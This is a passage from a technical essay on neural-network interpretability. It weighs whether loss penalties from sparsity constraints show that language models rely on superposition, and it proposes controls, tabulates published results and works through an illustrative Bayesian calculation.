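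*Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024) tested dense starts in models with sparse weights, where at most two weights in every group of four can be nonzero. For BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words, starting with dense training gave almost the same result as using a simple sparse method from the beginning. Moving the dense steps to the end helped far more. The weak effect of a dense start is mild evidence that sparse training had not been stuck with a poor solution. The benefit of a dense finish is not evidence that sparsity makes training harder, because the finished model no longer obeys the constraint.

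A shrinking loss penalty would also not necessarily show that the model can perform as well without superposition. Better training might let features share neurons within the activation limit, and the penalty would then disappear because superposition had returned.

Short training can also make a network appear to use superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports toy networks that, after 1,500 training steps, seemed to share dimensions between features although there were enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. By step 1,500, rare features had appeared in too few batches for the networks to finish learning them. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. An undertrained language model could likewise seem to rely on superposition that longer training would remove.

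### Lifting the constraint after training

Another control is to train a model with the sparsity constraint, then remove it and continue training while tracking the loss and the amount of superposition. If the constraint raised the loss by suppressing superposition, superposition should rise as the loss falls. If it raised the loss by reducing expressivity, the loss should fall and more neurons should become active, but superposition need not change.

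If the constraint raised the loss by making training harder, removing it should also lower the loss, because gradients can then reach neurons that the constraint had silenced. The experimenter can test for this by restoring the constraint and training a little longer. The model should keep much of its improvement if training had been stuck, but lose it if the model could reach the lower loss only without the constraint.

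Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) have already done the part of this experiment that concerns the loss. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, they trained language models with sparse weights and sparse activations in their MLP layers, then finished training without either constraint.

| Model size | Sparse steps, then dense steps | Loss | Loss of fully dense training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30,000, then 30,000 | 2.755 | 2.758 |
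| 7 billion parameters | 10,000, then 38,000 | 1.866 | 1.863 |

The smaller model's accuracy on six sets of test questions averaged 52.7%, the same as the dense model's. When all 60,000 steps were sparse, the six scores averaged 50.8% (the paper gives 46.7%, which does not match the scores it lists). Zhang and colleagues switched repeatedly between dense and sparse phases, finished with a dense one, and also reached performance comparable to dense training.

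A period of sparse training therefore doesn't necessarily do lasting harm, but neither study measured superposition, so they don't show how the networks changed once sparse training ended. The dense phases were also long enough for a network to learn a largely new solution, and Madhyastha and colleagues lifted the constraints on weights and activations together. A more informative experiment would lift only the activation constraint, for a small share of the training steps.

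Loss usually falls towards the end of training anyway, as the learning rate declines. A second copy of the model should therefore continue training under the constraint for the same number of steps. To lift an L1 or top-k constraint, the experimenter only has to set λ to zero or raise k. SoLU would need a gradual blend into GeLU, because a sudden switch would change the size of nearly every activation.

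The measurement of superposition is the weakest part. An autoencoder might find more features simply because more neurons are active. Training changes unrelated to activity limits can also affect the count. Bereska and colleagues studied adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs altered to fool it. They found that the estimated number of features could rise when the task was easy for the network's size and fell when the task was demanding, although they had expected adversarial training to reduce superposition everywhere.

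Even an accurate measurement would show only that superposition rose while the loss fell. Some of the added superposition could be accidental and do nothing to lower the loss. The evidence for a causal link would be stronger if the layers where superposition rose most also contributed most to the drop in loss. The experimenter could test this by lifting the constraint in one layer at a time.

### Separating activity from superposition

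Top-k and SoLU are meant to reduce superposition by limiting activity, so their loss penalties combine the effects of less superposition and less activity. An experimenter could separate these effects by testing two constraints. The first would limit the number of active neurons but let features overlap, and the second would prevent overlap but let any number of neurons be active. Preventing overlap should cause most of the increase in loss if superposition matters, while limiting activity should cause most of it if lost expressivity matters. If the penalties arise because the constraints make training harder, both should shrink with tuning.

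This is still a proposal, mainly because nobody has a clean version of either constraint. Mixture-of-experts models approximate the limit on activity. They divide each MLP layer into blocks called experts and use only a few on each token, but features can still overlap within an expert. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares toy versions with a dense network, all with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

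| Experts | Units per expert | Experts in use | Active units | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 45 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15,504 |

The dense network had the lowest loss however rare the features were, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The number of active units was almost the same in all three, so it cannot explain the narrowing. The last column, calculated from the other numbers, suggests that a wider choice of units to combine partly makes up for the limit. That would fit the explanation that the loss penalty comes from lost expressivity. But dividing the units among experts also stops features in different experts from interfering with each other, so these networks differ from the dense one in superposition as well as in activity.

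Constraints on overlap have a similar problem, because they can also change activation sparsity. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity*, penalized correlated activations while training Llama 2 7B to follow human preferences. The activations became less correlated, but their proxy for activation sparsity also rose, especially in deeper layers. In addition, they measured correlation between a layer's responses to different inputs. Low correlation of that kind does not imply that feature directions are perpendicular without strong assumptions, such as a linear layer and independent features.

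Sparse weights are another candidate control. Barez and colleagues regard SoLU's smuggling problem as a reason to make weights sparse across the whole network instead of constraining one layer's activations. A neuron with few connections cannot easily help compute hundreds of features, but any number of neurons can still be active. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a model of this type as a reference. The model has the dimensions of GPT-2 small, about 32% of the weights in its transformer layers are nonzero, and it has no activation constraint.

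Madhyastha and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter model with each type of sparsity separately, which makes their results the nearest thing to a paired comparison.

| Constraint throughout training | Loss | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.758 | none |
| At most two of every four activations nonzero | 2.755 | none |
| Stricter limit on activations | 2.789 | 0.031 |
| At most two of every four MLP weights nonzero | 2.844 | 0.086 |

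Halving the MLP weights removes about a third of the model's parameters outside the embeddings. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that alone would raise the loss by about 0.086 nats, which is the entire penalty from sparse weights. This penalty may therefore not be evidence of superposition, even though it is nearly three times the penalty from the stricter activation limit. A fairer test would enlarge the weight-sparse model until it had as many nonzero weights as the dense one.

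The model's squared ReLU already sets more than 90% of activations to zero, so the mild activation limit rarely removes anything and does not increase the loss.

### Breaking the penalty down by token

The explanations predict different loss penalties across tokens. If the constraint removes useful superposition, the penalty should be largest on tokens with a few rare features active, because sharing neurons works best there. On tokens with many active features, interference already harms the dense baseline, so the penalty should be smaller and might be negative. If the constraint instead reduces expressivity, the penalty should be largest on tokens with many active features, even if all of them are common.

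Harder training could damage rare features, as losing superposition would, because the model has few examples of them to learn from. Longer training should separate the two explanations, since it would reduce the damage if slow learning was the cause.

Nobody seems to have published this breakdown for a model trained under a sparsity constraint. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did something similar with trained models in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*. Without retraining a 35-billion-parameter model, they set the weakest 95% of activations to zero in the experts it selects for each token, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed on each token of its answers to school mathematics problems. The most affected 5% of tokens accounted for 55% of the total change, and the most affected 20% for 92%.

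This damage barely affected some tests, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 76.0%, because one bad token can make the rest of a long answer wrong. Park and colleagues then trained a small predictor to decide how many neurons each token needed. Accuracy on the mathematics problems returned to 89.8%, with about 93% of activations still at zero on average.

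Some tokens evidently need far more neurons than others. This is consistent with the loss penalty coming from lost expressivity, but a token with only a few features would also need many neurons if each feature were spread across many of them. The study does not separate tokens by rarity, and deleting activations from a trained model can raise the loss more than training a model with the same limit.

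If the loss increase fell mostly on rare tokens, superposition would not be the only possible explanation. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay raises the loss more on rare tokens than on common ones. Its mathematical analysis finds the same effect with the best possible weights in a simplified model, so poor training isn't the cause. An L1 penalty also favours small values over accurate predictions, and it might harm rare tokens for a similar reason.

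Rarity and activity are also partly linked. *Towards Being Parameter-Efficient* (2023) describes a translation model that can use more capacity for some tokens than for others. The tokens for which it used the least capacity tended to be frequent, such as punctuation marks and common word fragments. The tokens for which it used the most showed no strong relationship with frequency. An experimenter should therefore be able to compare common and rare tokens that both require a lot of capacity.

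A token's frequency is also a poor guide to how rare its features are. Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The token is common, but "die" in Afrikaans is a rare feature in mostly English text. Sorting tokens by the features that an autoencoder finds in the dense baseline would be better, although autoencoders tend to miss rare features. The most informative comparison is between tokens with a few rare features and tokens with many common ones.

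This control may take the least compute of the six, because it needs little new training. *Sparse Transformer* comes with public copies of all 35 models, including dense ones, all trained on the same text in the same order. The experimenter would need to train at least one more dense model from a different random start, to see how much the loss on individual tokens varies by chance. But the training text consists of simple stories, which may contain few of the rare features that matter most for this test.

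### The predictions side by side

| Control | If superposition caused the penalty | If lost expressivity caused it | If harder training caused it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace SoLU's LayerNorm with one gain | Penalty remains | Penalty remains | Penalty mostly disappears | Proposal only |
| Add the LayerNorm to the dense baseline | Helps SoLU much more than GeLU | Helps SoLU much more than GeLU | Helps SoLU much more, or helps both | One 16-layer model trained, loss unpublished |
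| Train the constrained model better | Penalty levels off above zero | Penalty levels off above zero | Penalty shrinks towards zero | Partly run for ReLU and L1, not for SoLU alone |
| Lift the constraint after training | Loss falls and superposition rises | Loss falls and activity rises, superposition need not | Loss stays lower after the constraint returns | Run for loss, not for superposition |
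| Pair a limit on activity with a limit on overlap | Limit on overlap does most damage | Limit on activity does most damage | Both penalties shrink with tuning | Proposal only |
| Break the penalty down by token | Most damage where a few rare features are active | Most damage where many features are active | Most damage to rare features, less after longer training | Proposal only for models trained with a constraint |

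### How little a bare penalty proves

A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. These two probabilities are called likelihoods, and multiplying the prior odds on the hypothesis by their ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. The likelihoods below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a dense model did or did not rely on superposition. If it did, a sparsity constraint would very probably raise the loss, say with probability 0.95. If it did not, the constraint would still probably raise the loss, because it also restricts other computations and makes training harder. Say this probability is 0.80. After seeing a penalty, the probability that the model relied on superposition is

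0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The penalty has hardly changed our view. We next add the recovery that followed SoLU's LayerNorm, with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.5, and then a control with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1. Each row starts from the probability we had after the preceding evidence, and the last two rows show the two possible outcomes of the control.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the model relied on superposition | Likelihood if it did not | Probability afterwards |
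|---|---|---|---|
| Loss penalty | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Recovery with the LayerNorm | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Control gives the result superposition predicts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Control does not give that result | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The control multiplies the odds by 8 if it succeeds and divides them by 4.5 if it fails. It would take about 12 independent results as weak as the bare penalty to shift the odds as much as one success.

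The figure of 0.62 assumes that the penalty and the recovery are independent evidence, which is doubtful. If SoLU's small outputs caused the penalty, a LayerNorm would almost certainly remove it. Suppose this raises the probability of recovery from 0.5 to 0.9 among models that have a penalty but do not rely on superposition. The probability of superposition given both results is then 0.48, slightly lower than before we saw either.

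A ratio as strong as 8 to 1 also requires a result that is improbable under every rival explanation, and the table of predictions suggests that few controls would produce such a result alone. Suppose superposition, lost expressivity and harder training each start with a one-third probability of being the main cause. Suppose also that the penalty remains after the LayerNorm is replaced with a gain, which has likelihoods of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 under the three explanations. The damage then proves to fall mainly on tokens with a few rare features, which has likelihoods of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5.

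| Results included | Superposition | Lost expressivity | Harder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain only | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Breakdown by token only | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Either result alone has a plausible explanation other than superposition. Together, the results make superposition by far the most probable explanation, because each is improbable under the alternative explanation for the other.
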